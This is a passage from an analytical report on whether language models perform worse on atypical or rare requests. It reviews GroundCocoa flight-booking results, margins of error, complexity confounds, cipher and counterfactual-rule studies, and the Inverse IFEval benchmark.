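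Kohli and colleagues observe that the drop on atypical queries is more noticeable in better models, but this may be mostly because those models have more points above chance to lose. If a model either knows the answer or guesses, only its score above 20% reflects skill. GPT-4 Turbo scored 44.66 points above chance on regular queries and 5.85 points less on atypical ones, a loss of 13% of its above-chance score. Mixtral also lost 13%, and Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini Pro lost about 10% each. By this measure, the four models with the highest scores were affected about equally. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception. It did slightly better on atypical queries, though by less than its margin of error.

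### Step-by-step prompts

The worked examples reduced the gap. For GPT-4 Turbo, the version with two flights raised accuracy by 3.11 points on regular queries and by 6.81 points on atypical ones. This could mean reasoning step by step helps a model overcome a bias toward typical requests.

But the worked example contained two atypical requirements, a ticket price of at least $1,800 and emissions above the average. In its explanation, a $7,379 ticket qualifies because it costs more than $1,800, and emissions 32% above the average meet the traveller's wish. So before the actual question, the prompt had already shown GPT-4 Turbo that such requests should be taken literally. If the model leans toward what people usually want, this demonstration alone could reduce the gap. To separate its effect from that of step-by-step reasoning, researchers could run the same prompt with a worked example that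 contains only regular requirements.

The change in the gap is also uncertain. The gap fell by 3.70 points, from 5.85 to 2.15, with a margin of error of about ±3.9 assuming the two runs are independent. The model answered the same questions both times, so the true margin is probably smaller, but calculating it would require the individual answers.

Kohli and colleagues also tried *least-to-most prompting*, which splits a request into parts and gives them to the model one at a time. It requires many prompts per question, so they used only 200 samples. This time GPT-4 Turbo did better on atypical queries, answering 47 of 88 correctly (53.41%), against 52 of 112 regular ones (46.43%). The reversed gap is 7.0 points with a margin of ±13.9, so the result is compatible with no gap or with the original one.

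Among the other least-to-most results, Mixtral's scores also fit 112 regular and 88 atypical samples. Llama 3.1 70B's scores, 68.18% on regular and 50.89% on atypical queries, fit only if the group sizes are reversed (60 of 88 and 57 of 112 correct). The two columns may have been swapped for this model, in which case it scored 17 points higher on the atypical queries. Gemini Pro's overall score of 41.90% can't be right for 200 samples, because it would mean 83.8 correct answers. The paper presents these runs as a limited evaluation, and they are too few and too inconsistent to support or weaken the skew explanation.

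### How much of the gap could be chance

A different draw of questions would have given different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger set and shows how to calculate the resulting uncertainty. If all samples are independent, the 95% margin of error for a gap is

1.96 · √( p_r(1 − p_r)/n_r + p_a(1 − p_a)/n_a )

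where p_r and p_a are the accuracies on regular and atypical samples, and n_r and n_a are the numbers of samples. The paper doesn't give the two numbers, but its totals imply them. GPT-4 Turbo's overall score of 62.34% lies 60% of the way from its atypical score to its regular one, so about 60% of the samples must be regular. That is roughly 2,925 regular samples and 1,924 atypical ones. The gap is then 5.85 points with a margin of ±2.8, which looks like clear evidence of a real difference.

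However, the samples aren't independent. A query with two attributes appears in about 12 samples on average, each time with different flights. If a model misreads the query, it will probably do badly on many of them. In the extreme case, where all answers to a query are right or wrong together, there are effectively only 728 observations. If these also split 60 to 40, the margin grows to ±7.2, or nearer ±8 after accounting for some queries appearing far more often than others, and the gap could easily be zero.

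The true margin lies between these extremes. The gap stops being distinguishable from zero once the margin is about 2.1 times the simple one, which happens if the correlation between answers to the same query is roughly 0.5. The correlation cannot be calculated without the individual answers, but other benchmarks give a rough idea of how much the margin might grow. Miller compared standard errors (which the formula multiplies by 1.96) with and without an adjustment for groups of related questions. The adjusted errors were 1.10 times as large as the unadjusted ones on one reading test, 1.88 times as large on a set of translated mathematics problems, and 3.05 times as large on another reading test. If the mathematics figure applied to GroundCocoa, the margin would be ±5.3 points and the gap would lie between about 0.6 and 11.1 points.

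Underestimated uncertainty seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing (2026) as finding that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. Corrected standard errors would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as large, and GPT-4 Turbo's gap could be zero if its standard error were 2.1 times as large.

Kohli and colleagues also report 22 pairs of regular and atypical scores and highlight the largest drop on the full benchmark. With that many comparisons, one or two differences may look significant by chance, and the largest will tend to overstate the real effect. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model scores, therefore corrects for every comparison made, not just those reported. GPT-4 Turbo's gap would remain significant after such a correction if the samples were independent, but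 not if Miller's factor of 1.88 were applied.

Several models show a gap in the same direction, but these results don't count as separate confirmations because all the models answered the same 728 queries. If the atypical queries happened to be harder for some unrelated reason, every capable model would do worse on them.

### Are the atypical queries more complex?

More data would reduce the role of chance, but it wouldn't help if the two groups differ in difficulty. There is a specific reason to suspect that they do. Three of the 11 attributes can make a query atypical: price, emissions and number of layovers. The more attributes a query has, the more likely it is to include one of them. If the program draws attributes evenly, the probability that a query with k attributes includes at least one of the three is

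1 − C(8, k) / C(11, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, so the fraction is the chance that all k attributes come from the other eight. The chance that at least one comes from outside those eight rises from 49% with two attributes to 94% with six.

The requirement also has to point in the unusual direction, for example toward a high price rather than a low one. The last row of the table is based on the assumption that this happens half the time. The numbers of samples and queries are from Kohli and colleagues. The two rows of percentages are this report's estimates, not counts from the released dataset.

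| Number of attributes | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 1,511 | 1,083 | 1,433 | 451 | 371 |
| Queries | 124 | 136 | 246 | 121 | 101 |
| Samples per query | 12.2 | 8.0 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Includes price, emissions or layovers | 49% | 66% | 79% | 88% | 94% |
| Estimated share atypical | 26% | 37% | 47% | 55% | 63% |

Weighted by the number of samples, these estimates imply that 40% of the benchmark is atypical. This matches the share implied by the published scores, so the assumptions are probably roughly correct. They also imply that atypical samples have 3.8 attributes on average and regular samples have 3.2.

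A difference in complexity alone can produce a gap in scores. Suppose a model gets 75% of simple queries and 50% of complex ones right, whether they are regular or atypical. If 60% of the regular queries are simple but only 40% of the atypical ones are, the model scores 65% on the regular group and 60% on the atypical group. These invented scores are close to GPT-4 Turbo's actual ones.

The share of the real gap that complexity explains depends on how quickly accuracy falls with each extra attribute. Accuracy would have to fall by almost 10 points per attribute for complexity to explain all 5.85 points. If it fell by 5 points per attribute, complexity would explain about half of the gap.

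Kohli and colleagues did find that complexity hurts. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell as queries contained more either-or statements, and as more attributes depended on each other. They also measured how mixed the evidence is for the correct flight. If a share p of all the individual conditions in the query is true of that flight, its *entropy* is

H = −( p · log₂ p + (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p) )

A flight that meets three of four conditions has an entropy of 0.81, and one that meets two of four has the maximum of 1. Both flights can still be correct answers, because an either-or statement needs only one of its parts to be true. GPT-4 Turbo's wrong answers rose sharply when entropy was high. But the researchers didn't compare regular and atypical queries of equal complexity or entropy. The number of attributes is also only a rough guide to difficulty. The researchers point out that adding attributes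 while keeping the number of accepted combinations fixed can make the conditions less dependent on each other.

Complexity could also account for the step-by-step results. If explaining each flight helps mainly with complex queries, and atypical queries are more often complex, it would narrow the gap between typical and atypical queries even if the model had no bias toward typical requests.

### What a better comparison would need

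Researchers can fix some of these problems with the existing data. Kohli and colleagues provide an online tool that displays the logic and conditions behind a query. With the same information for all 728 queries, researchers could reapply the three criteria, decide how to treat reversed conditions, and leave out atypical requirements that don't affect the answer.

They could then calculate the gap separately for queries with two attributes, three attributes and so on, and average the results using the same weights for both groups. They may also need to match the number of either-or statements, because each additional statement is another chance for an atypical requirement to appear. If the gap disappears after this matching, complexity explains it, but a gap that remains would support the skew explanation.

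The margins of error should treat each query as a unit. One way is to draw whole queries at random, over and over, and recalculate the gap each time. This method, called a clustered bootstrap, is built into *evalci*. Another is a *mixed-effects model*, which *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes for comparing several language models. Adapted to GroundCocoa, it would be

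score = average + effect of being atypical + effect of this query + remaining noise

The third term accounts for how hard each query is across all its samples, so the model doesn't treat 12 versions of one query as 12 independent pieces of evidence.

New queries would allow a much stronger test, in which two requests differ only in the direction of one constraint. Suppose only two of the five flights meet all of a traveller's non-price conditions, and one costs $700 and the other $1,300. The $700 flight is right if the traveller asks for a price under $1,000, but changing "under" to "over" makes the $1,300 flight right. The flights, the number of conditions and the steps stay the same, and any other oddity in the request affects both versions equally.

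This design also needs less data. When two sets of scores come from the same questions, the variance of their difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 · Cov(A, B)

The last term, the covariance, is large when both scores tend to be high or low on the same questions. Miller uses the formula to compare two models, but it also works for one model on two versions of a request. If the true accuracies are 65% and 59%, and scores on the two versions have a correlation of 0.5, researchers would need about 510 pairs of requests to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. With unrelated requests, they would need about 1,020 in each group, or twice as many in total.

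*GraphNIAH* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about networks described in long texts, uses both a paired and an unpaired test. It compares a model's scores at different levels of reasoning effort on the same 100 questions, so it uses the exact McNemar test for paired data, which counts only the questions where one setting succeeded and the other failed. Texts of different lengths required different questions, so it compares those scores with Fisher's exact test, which assumes that the two sets of answers are independent.

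Even with clean pairs of this kind, researchers would have to measure how rare the reversed requests are in the training data. GroundCocoa pools three atypical requirements that may well differ in frequency. Some travellers ask for a long stopover, but probably few, if any, want above-average emissions. If rarity causes the failures, the drop should be largest for the rarest of the three when complexity is equal. The published scores combine all three, so researchers can't use them to test this.

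## Matched pairs: equal steps, unequal frequency

Nobody appears to have run the flight test described above, in which two requests differ only in the direction of one constraint, but researchers have built similar pairs from puzzles. The two puzzles in a pair take the same steps to solve, but one is far more common. If a model does worse on the rare puzzle, the reason can't be that the puzzle has more conditions to check, which was the main objection to the GroundCocoa comparison.

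The difficulty objection still partly holds, because steps that are equal on paper may not be equal inside a model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched three models for *circuits*, the parts of a network that account for its behaviour on a task. It kept each task's rule fixed and varied surface features of the questions. Across 136 pairs of variants, a circuit found on one variant often failed to explain what the model did on the other. A model may therefore use an efficient circuit for the common version of a task and a less efficient one for the rare version. More training on the common version could produce that difference, but so could something unrelated to frequency, such as how the text divides into tokens.

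### One cipher, two shifts

McCoy and colleagues ran the founding study of this kind in 2023, on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One of their tasks was the letter-shifting cipher mentioned earlier. To decode a message with a shift of k, take each letter's position in the alphabet and compute

decoded position = coded position − k, plus 26 if the result is below 1

The word "Well" becomes "Iqxx" with a shift of 12 and "Jryy" with a shift of 13. Decoding the two versions letter by letter looks like this:

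| Shift 12 | Subtract 12 | Shift 13 | Subtract 13 | Decoded letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (9) | −3, so 23 | J (10) | −3, so 23 | W |
| q (17) | 5 | r (18) | 5 | e |
| x (24) | 12 | y (25) | 12 | l |
| x (24) | 12 | y (25) | 12 | l |

After the subtraction, the numbers are identical, so anyone who can decode one shift can decode the other. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 correctly decoded the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." With a shift of 12, it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The first four words have the right lengths, but the rest is fluent English with little connection to the message.

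In the full test, GPT-4 decoded 100 ordinary sentences with every shift from 1 to 25. It got 82% right with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and about 50% with a shift of 13. With each of the remaining shifts, it got less than 3%. The size of the shift can't explain this, because GPT-4 did well with shifts of 1 and 3 but failed with 2. Moving 13 places forward or backward leads to the same letter, so a model that goes the wrong way with a shift of 13 still gets the right answer. Shifts of 1 and 3 don't have this advantage, yet GPT-4 did better on them.

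### Counting how often a task occurs

Kohli and colleagues judged by eye which flight requests were rare. McCoy and colleagues counted how often different cipher shifts appeared in C4, a public collection of web text. They searched for phrases such as "Caesar cipher" and "rot-13", the usual name for the shift of 13, and read the results to remove false matches, including a gene called ROT2. The three most common shifts were 1, 3 and 13, which were also the three that GPT-4 could decode. A shift of 13 was about 60 times as common as a shift of 2.

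These counts depend on the assumptions that C4 resembles OpenAI's secret training data and that the number of texts that mention a shift is proportional to the number that demonstrate it. The results give some reason to doubt the second assumption. A shift of 13 was by far the most common in C4, yet GPT-4 did better on shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues point out that people use 13 mainly to hide spoilers on forums, whereas 1 and 3 appear mostly in texts that explain ciphers. A model may well learn more from an explanation than from a hidden spoiler, so a count of mentions is only a rough measure of how much practice the model has had with a shift.

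They compared common and rare versions of several other tasks. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in percent.

| Task | Common version | Rare version | Estimated frequency ratio | Common | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pig Latin, two real variants | add "way" | add "hay" | 68 to 8 | 42 | 23 |
| Pig Latin, real and invented | add "ay" | add "uv" | rare version invented | 39 | 13 |
| Acronyms | first letters | second letters | no count | 76 | 3 |
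| Arithmetic | × 9/5, + 32 | × 7/5, + 31 | no count | 33 | 0 |
| Sorting words | alphabetical | reverse alphabetical | about 150 to 1 | 80 | 32 |
| Sorting numbers | descending | ascending | about 1.5 to 1 | 80 | 82 |

Pig Latin is a children's language game in which players move the consonants at the start of a word to the end and add "ay", so "flight" becomes "ightflay". Words that start with a vowel get a fixed ending that varies between groups of players, so "economy" can become "economyway" or "economyhay". The two real variants in the table treat most words identically and differ by one letter on the rest, which makes them one of the most closely matched pairs in the study. GPT-4 still scored 19 points lower on the rarer one. The frequency estimate is less certain, because it is based on 68 texts for the more common variant and 8 for the rarer one, from a collection called the Pile.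 When the models translated out of Pig Latin instead of into it, the variant made no significant difference.

The acronym pair is less well matched, because people also find it easier to pick out the first letter of a word than the second. McCoy and colleagues showed that GPT-4 could spell 99.9% of a list of common words, so it had access to the letters, but that doesn't make the two tasks equally easy.

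The arithmetic pair has a different problem. Multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so a model may have memorised many of the answers from weather reports and recipes. The rare formula has no familiar answers to memorise. To reduce this problem in a related test, the researchers used only numbers above 500 that weren't multiples of ten, which ruled out 99.8% of the conversions they found in a sample of C4. Both models did much better when the prompt mentioned Celsius and Fahrenheit, although it also spelled out the formula. The models may have had a general method that the familiar setting helped them use, or they may have memorised even unusual temperatures.

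Sorting is the most useful comparison for the flight example, because the rare version reverses the common one. GPT-4's accuracy fell by 48 points when it had to sort words in reverse, but barely fell when it had to sort numbers in reverse. The phrases "in ascending order" and "in descending order" appear about equally often in C4, so GPT-4 seems to have had trouble with rare reversals, not with reversals in general. A request for the most expensive ticket is a common reversal.

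### Holding the task fixed and changing the answer

In some of these pairs, the rare task may also lead to a rarer answer, as when a Pig Latin word ends in "hay" instead of "way". To study the effect of the answer alone, McCoy and colleagues kept the task the same and varied the output probability. They started with sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" For a second set, they replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, which gave "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" They shuffled the words of the second set to make a third, then encoded all three with a shift of 13.

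GPT-4 decoded 51% of the news sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones. Decoding each letter takes the same subtraction in both cases, and the sentences in the three sets looked about equally improbable once encoded. The pattern held when GPT-4 put reversed sentences back in order (97% against 53%) and when it translated from Pig Latin (83% against 28%).

Shuffled sentences are much stranger than anything a traveller would ask for, so these drops probably overstate the effect of a merely unusual answer. In a test closer to real language, the correct acronym was always a real word, either common, like STOPPED, or rare, like GAMELIN. GPT-4's accuracy fell by only 9 points, from 76% for common words to 67% for rare ones.

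Another test replaced one word of an ordinary sentence with a similar but implausible one. GPT-4 decoded the "owl" in "a bridge of their owl" as "own". Across the set, both models gave the plausible word more often than the correct one. This fits the account in which a prior over likely text competes with the evidence. It also resembles the error that the second traveller fears, an answer that would have been right for a more normal request. People sometimes make such corrections too. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" as if the daughter had received the candle.

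### What changes when models reason first

Step-by-step prompts helped GPT-4 decode, but didn't remove the pattern. When the prompt included a worked example that went letter by letter, GPT-4's scores for shifts of 13 and 2 no longer differed significantly, but its scores for shifts of 13 and 12 still did.

The same five researchers repeated part of the study in 2024 on a preview of o1, which reasons before it answers. o1 scored about equally on the common and rare versions of most tasks. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, they warn that this could be a ceiling effect. On acronyms, for example, o1 scored 100% on the common version and 99.9% on the rare one, which leaves no room for a gap to appear.

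They therefore made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially more accurate at sorting it alphabetically than in reverse. On ciphers, o1 scored similarly with shifts of 13 and 12 when the hidden message was an ordinary sentence, but did better with the more common shift of 13 when the message was a less probable sentence.

The effect of output probability was easier to see. On ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. GPT-4's had ranged from 13% to 51%, so o1 was far more accurate at every level, but its accuracy still fell 45 points from the most probable answers to the least.

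OpenAI hid o1's reasoning but reported its length in tokens, so the researchers could use length as a second measure of difficulty. The model used far more tokens for the rare cipher and the rare acronyms than for the common ones, though its accuracy was nearly the same. On the other three tasks, the rare and common versions took almost the same number of tokens. A model can evidently compensate for having seen fewer training examples by reasoning longer, which can't be seen from accuracy alone.

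### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took 11 tasks that models did well and changed an assumption behind each. For instance, they switched addition from base 10 to base 9, where the procedure is the same except that you carry at nine instead of ten. To add 27 and 15 in base 9, you add 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so you write 3 and carry 1. The answer is 43, rather than the 42 you would get in base 10.

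A model could fail because it missed or misunderstood the changed rule. The researchers tested this with an easier question about the same rule, such as which number comes after 28 in base 9 (30). The table shows GPT-4's results in percent for seven tasks when the prompt told it to think step by step.

| Task | Changed rule | Usual rule | Changed rule | Understanding check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
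| Adding two-digit numbers | base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Predicting a program's output | lists start at 1, not 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Drawing logical conclusions | premises defy common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Placing objects on a map | north and south swapped | 98.0 | 71.0 | 100.0 |
| Completing a set in a card game | one matching rule inverted | 100.0 | 61.0 | 96.0 |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal | knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |
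| Naming a note in a melody | unusual key | 64.3 | 44.9 | 94.3 |

The chess result is the starkest, because half of the openings were legal, so guessing would have scored about 50%. Misunderstanding explains only a small part of the drop. If GPT-4 had failed one sum in ten because it didn't grasp base 9, and had done as well as usual on the rest, it would have scored about 88%, which is 50 points above its actual score. The check is easier than the task, though, so a model could pass it and still lose track of the rule halfway through a sum.

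Wu and colleagues assumed, without counting, that the usual version of each task is more common in text, which is hard to dispute. Their assumption that the two versions are equally difficult is weaker, as they acknowledge. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average than in base 10, and base 11 needs an extra symbol. A musician might find a note in an unusual key by recalling it in the usual key and then converting, which adds a step.

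GPT-4's addition scores in different number bases are partial evidence that frequency matters. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, while hardly anyone uses 9 or 11. GPT-4 scored 74.0% in base 16, which needs six extra symbols, and 56.5% in base 11, which needs one. It also scored 60.2% in base 8 and 38.6% in base 9, although 9 is closer to the familiar 10. If difficulty or distance from the usual rule caused the failures, GPT-4 should have scored higher in base 11 than in base 16, and higher in base 9 than in base 8.

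The team also added solved sums to the prompt. With 16 of them, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose to 88.4%, and the gap to base 10 shrank from about 60 points to under 12. Sixteen examples are very few compared with a training set, so GPT-4 must already have had most of what it needed. The examples either cued the right method or indicated which parts of its usual method to change. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that GPT-4 hadn't learned the skill because base 9 is rare, but it fits a model that has the skill and starts with the wrong method.

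Scores under the usual and changed rules also tended to rise and fall together. As the numbers being added went from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. On most tasks, models that did better under the usual rule also did better under the changed one. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that models use some general reasoning along with habits specific to the usual rule, so they reject the simple choice between the two in their title. There were exceptions. When the researchers rotated the map by 180 degrees, GPT-4's score fell from 98% to 9%, while that of Google's PaLM-2 rose from 84% to 91%.

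These models are now several generations old. *Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) used the same approach on 14 newer models, though most date from 2024 or 2025. Each model read a short commentary on a football penalty shootout with five shots per side and had to name the winner. Under one changed rule, a team scored when it missed the net. Since hits and misses were equally likely, the model had to count just as many events as before.

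Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Nemotron Ultra, made no mistakes under any rule. Among models without extended reasoning, accuracy fell when misses scored, from 98.8% to 95.6% for five cheap models and from 93.7% to 84.6% for seven higher-priced ones. About half of the second drop came from Gemma 2 27B, which fell from 81% to 48%. Three of the seven lost one percentage point or less.

Strangeness alone didn't cause errors. The cheap models did as well as usual when hits earned ice cream, when teams shot a net at a ball, and when the lowest score won. The last of these rules is familiar from golf, and the first two don't affect the counting. The rule that caused errors required models to treat a word that normally means failure as a success. Albright and colleagues are cautious about the reason. They found that models were less certain when they were wrong, but point out that this doesn't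 establish a bias toward the real world.

They also report that solved examples made models worse, the opposite of what Wu and colleagues found. However, they drew this test's questions from the half that models had found hardest, so the decline may have come from the questions rather than the examples. On these harder questions, the two reasoning models scored 99% under the real rule and 91% under the rule that counts misses. As with o1, a gap appeared once scores were no longer perfect. But they selected the hard questions separately for each rule, so the two sets may not have been equally hard.

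### Would people do worse too?

Most people would struggle to add in base 9 or recite the alphabet backward. If people lose as much accuracy as models do, the altered tasks may simply be harder. Neither McCoy and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues tested people. Wu and colleagues suggest that people would do worse under time pressure but could adapt with enough time. McCoy and colleagues expect rarity to lower people's accuracy too, but by less, because people can apply one abstract method to every shift of a cipher.

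Comparing models with people can show whether models depend more on practice with the common version, but it can't fully separate difficulty from rarity, because people have also had more practice at that version.

In *Structured, flexible, and robust*, Collins, Wong and colleagues (2022) made such a comparison with tasks much closer to everyday requests. They asked 240 people and GPT-3 either to plan how to reach a goal or to explain an odd event. The goals ranged from cleaning dirty dishes to getting a sofa onto a roof. In a second round, a new group had to answer without the most common noun from the first round's answers. In a third, answers could not use any of the first round's nouns. Other people then rated the answers from 1 to 7 without knowing who or what had written them.

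These restrictions make the task harder by ruling out the obvious solutions, so the human scores are needed as a baseline. Ratings fell for both people and GPT-3, but significantly more for GPT-3. Ratings of people's plans fell only slightly, while ratings of their explanations clearly fell. The researchers also asked participants how typical each goal or event was. GPT-3 was more sensitive than people to an untypical goal when writing plans, but the difference wasn't significant for explanations.

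In 2022, GPT-3's performance did drop more than people's when the usual answer was unavailable, but GPT-3 was much weaker than today's models and had not gone through post-training. More recent evidence points to a smaller difference. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports a test of everyday causal reasoning with 142 people and 46 models. People averaged 71%, and the best open model, Gemma 4 31B, did about as well. People and a smaller Gemma model mostly struggled with the same kinds of question, with a correlation of 0.89 across categories. The test didn't vary how common the questions were, so it can't show whether rarity affects people and models equally. But it does undermine the assumption that a model's errors on everyday questions must come from a quirk of its training data that people don't share.

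### Rare wordings

A common request can also be written in an unusual way. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to multiply three-digit numbers written in different formats. It got 46% right with digits, 39% with ordinary words and 17% with words that alternated between small and capital letters. The difference between digits and ordinary words wasn't statistically significant, so only the alternating capitals clearly lowered accuracy.

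Sentence structure can affect a model's answer even when every word is normal. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models link a topic to a sentence pattern, meaning an order of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, name, verb. Zewe's MIT News article, *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, gives the example "Where is Paris located?" A model that has often met this pattern in questions about countries might answer "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

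To test this, the researchers fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, on about 21,600 facts. Each subject had its own sentence pattern, so facts about countries always came in one form and facts about genres in another. The patterns were deliberately vague, so they gave no hint of the subject. The largest model completed 94% of the facts in the pattern it had learned for them, but only 40% in a pattern from another subject. The two smaller models' scores fell by 41 and 51 percentage points. The facts were the same in both cases, so the unfamiliar combination of subject and pattern must have caused the drop.

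The nonsense example makes the problem look worse than it was. When the researchers filled a familiar pattern with random words, the fine-tuned models gave the answer expected from that pattern only 13% to 24% of the time. Models also handled natural rewording within a subject fairly well, especially the largest, which scored 84%.

In ordinary training data, each subject comes in many sentence patterns, so the link between subject and pattern should be weaker. Shaib and colleagues looked for this link in models they hadn't fine-tuned, using tasks from a public instruction-tuning collection. When they used sentence patterns from another task, OLMo 2 7B's score fell from 85% to 48% at judging the mood of tweets and from 61% to 46% at deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Llama 4 Maverick, a much larger model, stayed at 33% on the first task and fell only from 84% to 81% on the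 second. According to Zewe, the team has not yet studied reasoning models.

Rare vocabulary has a clearer effect. Linguists test a model's grammar with pairs of sentences, one correct and one not, and check whether the model prefers the correct one. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) builds these pairs with common, rare or very rare words in the same grammatical construction. Six models with no training beyond pretraining were asked directly whether sentences were correct. On the worst-affected construction, which concerns what words like "himself" can refer to, they scored on average 17.9 points lower with very rare words than with common ones. On a construction where a verb drops its object, their scores fell by 14.4 points, but the drop was only 2.7 points for seven models when the researchers instead compared the probabilities each model gave to the two sentences. The models seem to have learned more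 about the rare words than their direct answers showed. The researchers also argue that the drops don't purely reflect a loss of grammatical knowledge, since the permitted uses of a rare verb may themselves be unclear.

In *LongTail-Swap* (2025), accuracy dropped sharply from the most frequent words to the rarest, but models still did significantly better than chance on words that had occurred only once in their training data. One possible reason is that a single example is enough to teach a model something about a word. Another is that rare words consist of familiar pieces, just as a reader can guess what "unbookable" means without having seen it before.

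### From puzzles to flights

The puzzles are strong evidence that rare tasks, wordings and answers can each lower accuracy when the steps stay the same. They are less informative about the second traveller's request, which is probably easier for a model than a rare cipher. Decoding with a shift of 12 was almost absent from the text that McCoy and colleagues searched, whereas the steps in the traveller's request are familiar from other tasks and only the wish is rare. The sorting result suggests that models can still perform a common operation when it is reversed, but the shootout result suggests that they may fail when the operation conflicts with what a word normally implies. The traveller's request may create such a conflict, because a high fare or a long journey is normally bad, as a missed penalty is.

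The effect of rare answers depends on whether the model has to write them out. In GroundCocoa, a model only has to choose one of five listed flights, so its final reply never has to include an improbable sentence. To answer correctly, a travel assistant that writes an itinerary or explains why three stops are ideal does have to include one. The cipher results suggest that such an assistant would make more errors, although the acronym test suggests that they may be few when the answer is merely uncommon.

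None of the studies that compared common and rare tasks reports accuracy for a model released in 2026, and several of the newer models they tested had perfect scores. A current model might well get both versions of a simple flight request right every time. Researchers could still look for an effect by adding conditions until the model makes mistakes, as the o1 study did with its lists of words, or by counting the tokens the model uses on each version. If it uses twice as many tokens to find a flight over $1,000 as one under $1,000, from the same list and with the same number of suitable flights, the rare request is harder for it even if it never gets one wrong.

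## Tests built from instructions that reverse trained habits

Developers train assistants to behave in certain ways, such as answering correctly and setting out advice as a list. Researchers can write instructions that require the opposite, which is simpler than using matched pairs because it doesn't take two versions of every task. If models fail on rare requests because training has made the usual response a habit, these instructions should cause many failures.

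*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) introduced the main test of this kind. The researchers, from ByteDance Seed and three Chinese universities, had worked on annotation for instruction tuning and noticed that annotators try to make every response correct, tidy and easy to read. They argue that this leaves models with "cognitive inertia", a tendency to keep giving the usual kind of response when a user asks for something else.

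### Eight habits and their opposites

The team reviewed widely used instruction-tuning datasets, listed the habits the data would teach, and inverted those habits to create eight types of question. The examples below are shortened.

| Type | Trained habit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question correction | Assume that the question is sound | Two workshops make 36 and 40 televisions a day. How many do they make in 20 days: 1,516, 1,517, 1,518 or 1,519? (The answer is 1,520.) |
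| Intentional textual flaws | Write without errors | Answer in three sentences containing one, two and three typos |
| Code without comments | Explain code with comments | Write a command that exports a database, with no comments |
| Counter-conventional formatting | Break advice into lists or paragraphs | Give ten tips for a good physique without lists or paragraph breaks |
| Deliberately incorrect answers | Answer correctly | Answer ten easy questions, but get only five right |
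| Instructional induction | Use the standard method for a classic problem | Two friends run to the end of a 400-metre path at different speeds. How far does each run? |
| Mid-turn instruction modification | Follow one fixed instruction | Several questions about gemstones, each withdrawn, and then a request for the number of sides of a triangle |
| Counterfactual answering | State true facts | According to this passage, who wrote *The Hound of the Baskervilles*? (The passage names H.G. Wells.) |

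Specialists wrote the first questions by hand, language models generated many more, and experts reviewed the results. The final set has 506 questions in both Chinese and English, or 1,012 in total, across 23 subject areas.

Other language models judge the answers. The first judge agreed with marks checked by human experts in 88% of cases. The team then picked the best judge for each type of question, improved the marking instructions and added examples, which raised agreement to 98%. If they used the same answers to choose the judges and to measure them, the 98% figure is slightly too high.

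Some of the questions aren't unconventional instructions in the sense used here. In question correction, the user's request is ordinary but contains a mistake. The runners' question is also ordinary, though it resembles a harder problem. Zhang, Lei and colleagues don't claim that the instructions are useful in practice, but compare them to IQ test items, which may measure a general ability even though nobody meets them in daily life.

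The evidence that these instructions are rare is also weak. The team calls some of them "exceedingly rare" in standard instruction-tuning data, based on its review and its experience of annotation, but gives no counts. It doesn't estimate how common they are in pretraining data either, where forum posts full of typos and code without comments must both be common.

### Scores by type of instruction

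The table gives English scores in percent. The first two columns are OpenAI models set to a high level of reasoning effort.

| Type | o3 | GPT-5 | Qwen3-235B, thinking | Qwen3-235B, not thinking | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 75.66 | 73.72 | 54.22 | 40.28 | 34.42 |
| Question correction | 56.67 | 60.00 | 5.93 | 34.81 | 17.78 |
| Textual flaws | 88.37 | 83.72 | 56.59 | 35.66 | 37.98 |
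| Code without comments | 82.93 | 83.74 | 79.67 | 85.37 | 71.95 |
| Unusual formatting | 68.35 | 72.73 | 57.91 | 21.72 | 30.30 |
| Deliberately wrong answers | 78.85 | 75.27 | 58.42 | 21.86 | 28.70 |
| Instructional induction | 70.56 | 64.94 | 40.26 | 46.75 | 38.96 |
| Changed instructions | 84.57 | 78.40 | 64.81 | 59.26 | 50.00 |
| Counterfactual answering | 82.10 | 76.54 | 68.52 | 51.85 | 61.73 |

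With 506 questions, the overall scores have a margin of error of about four points, so o3 and GPT-5 are statistically tied. Each question type has only 41 to 99 questions in English, so its margin is wider, at roughly 8 to 15 points.

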